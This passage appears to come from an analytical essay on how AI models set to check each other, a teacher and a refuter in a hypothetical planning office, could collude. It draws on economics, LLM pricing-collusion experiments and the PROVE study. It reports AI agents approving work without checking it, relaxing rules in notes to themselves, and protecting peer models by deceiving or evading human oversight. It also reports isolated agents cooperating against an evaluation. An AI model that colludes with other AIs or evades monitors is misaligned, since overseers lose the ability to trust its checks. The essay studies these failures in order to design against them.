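| 100 | Neither | 100, 100 | none is stable |
| 125 | Easy flaws | 125, 100 | 0.80 |
| 400 | Easy flaws | 400, 100 | 0.25 |

In the last two rows, models without a bargain teach sound concepts and earn 100 each. A model that cheats on the bargain teaches a sound concept but still earns the reward for refuting its partner's flawed one.

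The bottom row should worry the planning office, because a thorough search needed a bounty of 400 to break even. The office can keep that bounty if it also charges the teacher 300 for each refuted concept. A refutation then leaves the teacher 400 worse off, since it also misses out on the 100 it would have earned, and the refuter gains 400. Together they receive 100 whether or not the concept is refuted, as in a constant-sum game. A charge above 300 makes easy flaws unprofitable, but the pair can then gain again if the refuter stays silent. Honest teachers also incur the charge whenever the judge upholds a false refutation.

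This balance fails when the computing used in a search is deducted from the refuter's reward. If a search reduces the reward by 10 and finds half of the flaws, the pair must receive at least 120 for a refuted concept, or it gains more by staying silent. But finding an obvious flaw requires no deduction, so any total above 100 makes farming profitable. No combination of bounty and charge satisfies both conditions. The office can avoid the problem by giving the refuter a fixed computing budget that isn't deducted from its reward, or by giving a smaller reward for obvious flaws.

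### Bribing a supervisor

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed an owner who hires a supervisor to find out how productive a worker is. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence, and can hide it but not forge it. A highly productive worker may pay the supervisor to hide the evidence, because the owner would expect more after seeing it. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. In the planning office, the teacher has 100 at stake, so this rule gives the same bounty of 100.

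A bribe may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker, in which case the owner can pay less to deter it. When two models swap roles, the bribe is a favour returned one cycle later. A model with a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.8 values a future 100 at 80, so any bounty above 80 is enough to end the collusion. However, *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) points out that the contract is more complicated when the supervisor dislikes risk. Paying for evidence discourages bribes but also makes the supervisor's income uncertain, so the owner has to balance the two effects.

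The supervisor can also agree not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish hiding what an inspection found from taking a payment to stop inspecting. If a refuter never opens the fuel contracts, its working log will contain no evidence that it concealed a flaw. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the owner can ignore this second kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. The search-cost example is consistent with this, since a refuter with no search costs saves nothing by stopping.

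These models don't specify how two AI systems would strike a bargain. Nobody could enforce it for them, and the designers might not let them communicate. However, pricing experiments show that some algorithms can collude without communicating.

### Algorithms that learned not to compete

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will eventually earn. They consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with lower prices for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. This also happened when the researchers varied the costs, demand and number of firms.

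Q-learning programs need a long training period in the market before they reach such prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models get there quickly, with no extra training. They put two GPT-4 agents in charge of two firms with a unit cost of 1. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first one sells

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

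Under this formula, if both firms compete, they charge about 1.47 and each earn about 22.3 per period. At the price that maximises their combined profit, about 1.92, each earns 33.7. A firm that undercuts that price while its rival sticks to it can earn about 41.2. By the same calculation as for the teacher and refuter, a truce holds if $\delta$ is at least about 0.4, so colluding is much easier in this market than in the example with an 80 bounty.

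Each run lasted 300 periods. Before setting a price, an agent saw up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest collusion or reveal that the rival was a computer program. Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions, one with a repeated statement that profit was the goal and the other with a reminder that lower prices usually mean more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to the maximum the two firms could have earned together.

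The agents' notes help explain why. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such a small share would be weak evidence by itself, so the researchers also went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with one of these sentences. The agent then set substantially higher prices than before. A refuter could similarly hold back because it expects the teacher to retaliate when they swap roles.

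Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and found the same general pattern. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not. An office therefore can't rely on its refuter's own answer about whether it would hide a flaw.

A teacher and a refuter can also keep a truce by dividing topics between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. A refuter could similarly report many staffing errors but ignore a teacher's mistakes about suppliers, and its total number of refutations would not reveal the arrangement.

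Some differences between the participants weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models raised prices above the competitive level.

| Pricing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Alike | 22% |
| One more patient than the other | 10% |
| One with access to more data | 7% |

Collusion also broke up when more language models competed or when the researchers set language models against Q-learning programs. But it continued when they paired a larger model with a smaller one, because one led and the other followed. Pairing the teacher with a bigger or smaller version of itself may therefore provide little protection. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high in some tests with different kinds of pricing agent, so mixing kinds of agent doesn't reliably prevent collusion either.

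### Agents that stopped checking each other

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten episodes in which two AI agents each completed a task and then accepted or rejected the other's result. An agent was supposed to accept only after reading its partner's complete work log. But the logs were usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent could send only about 1,000 characters, so the rule required them to reject.

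After each verdict, the agents learned whether their partner's work had been correct, as it was in 87% of cases. An agent that followed the rule therefore kept learning that it had been wrong to reject. If the partner is right with probability $p$, accepting without the log earns an average of $10p$ points and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, so accepting earns more whenever $p$ is above one half. Many agents wrote themselves notes that relaxed the rule, and then began to accept. Before any further training, two copies of Qwen3.6-27B both accepted without the logs in 65% of episodes. More capable models weren't safer, as two copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest task success of ten models from an earlier study, did so in 82% of episodes.

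The planning office would create the same incentive if it scored a refuter on whether a concept eventually proved sound. When 95% of concepts are sound, the refuter can do well by approving everything. A penalty for approving bad work would have to be very large to prevent this. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection loses 1, and a wrong acceptance loses $1 + \lambda$. Luo and colleagues prove that unchecked approval still pays more than rejection unless

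$$\lambda \ge \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

At their success rate of 87%, $\lambda$ has to be about 11. At 95%, it has to be 36.

Their solution was to make the reward for a verdict depend on whether the agent had seen the evidence. An agent that had received the full log earned 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log lost 1 point for accepting and scored 0 for rejecting. Training on this reward cut the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. The final test used only ten sequences of tasks, all from the same environment as the training.

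One result from Luo and colleagues suggests that the agents weren't keeping an agreement, although the researchers call the original behaviour collusion. When an untrained agent was paired with a trained one that kept rejecting its work, the untrained agent still accepted without the log 69% of the time, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. If the two had had an agreement, the untrained agent would have retaliated. Each agent had apparently learned from the feedback that checking brought no benefit.

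The remedy is also harder to apply to taught concepts. A program can confirm that a complete log arrived, and could confirm that a refuter examined 50 plans, but it can't confirm that the refuter looked for what the reserves in those plans had in common.

### Can designers keep the players apart?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could safely use even superhuman AIs to check one another by making collusion difficult. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argued that collusion is easier when the participants are few and similar, communicate freely, meet repeatedly, and see what the others do. It is also easier when they all know these conditions hold and when the scheme can survive a few defectors. Designers can reverse each condition by using many different systems with opposed tasks, restricting communication between them, and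 having fixed models answer one question at a time without access to earlier exchanges.

Two models that swap roles meet most of Drexler's conditions for collusion. The one weakness in their collusion is that a single report is enough to expose a flaw, and adding refuters makes this more of a problem for them. Suppose five models take turns teaching, the other four can attack each concept, and all reports stay sealed until the end of the cycle. A model that breaks a truce among all five can collect four bounties of 80, or 320 in total. If it still loses only 20 in each later cycle, the truce requires a $\delta$ of at least 0.94, compared with 0.8 for two models.

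That calculation treats the five models as separate decision-makers. Critics of Drexler's view reply that sufficiently capable AIs could predict one another well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages. This is easiest to picture with copies of one model. If a copy expects the others to reason exactly as it does, it compares only two outcomes, one where they all attack and earn 80 each and one where they all keep quiet and earn 100 each. It would keep quiet even in a single cycle, with no threat of retaliation, and replacing its partner with another copy wouldn't change its choice. Current language models choose their words partly at random, though, so copies don't always decide alike.

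If the total reward stays at 100 whether or not the refuter attacks, even perfect copies gain nothing by keeping quiet. This protection works only if the reward alone affects their choices. Critics point out that two systems with goals of their own will rarely want exactly opposite things. If both would benefit from a plan that counts as acceptable under the flawed concept, they have a reason to leave the concept unchallenged, whatever the reward. Drexler answers that this assumes AIs are agents with lasting goals, whereas the systems he has in mind perform limited tasks and may know little about the wider situation. Neither side has a proof, and the disagreement depends largely on what future systems will be like.

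Some evidence suggests that current models respond to more than their assigned goals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that all eight models tested acted to protect another model, including by deceiving or evading human oversight, although they had only been told about their past dealings with it and had not been instructed to protect it. They protected even uncooperative partners, but protected cooperative ones more often, at rates of up to 99%. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers think the cause could be a general aversion to harming others or "something resembling AI solidarity". Either could lead a refuter to spare a teacher without expecting a favour in return, and raising the bounty might not stop it.

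The resemblance to the planning office is limited, because refuting a concept doesn't normally put its teacher at risk of shutdown. The resemblance would be closer if the office replaced every teacher whose concept failed and told the refuter so. The office could instead remove the teacher's name, their shared history and the consequences of a refutation from the material it sends the refuter.

Keeping the models apart may be harder in practice than in theory. Luo and colleagues report that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another worked together against the evaluation they were in. They also note that restricting what agents remember reduces unchecked approval but makes the agents less useful for long tasks. A refuter that examines one concept at a time would lose less of its usefulness, but it could no longer learn that a particular teacher tends to forget about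 suppliers.
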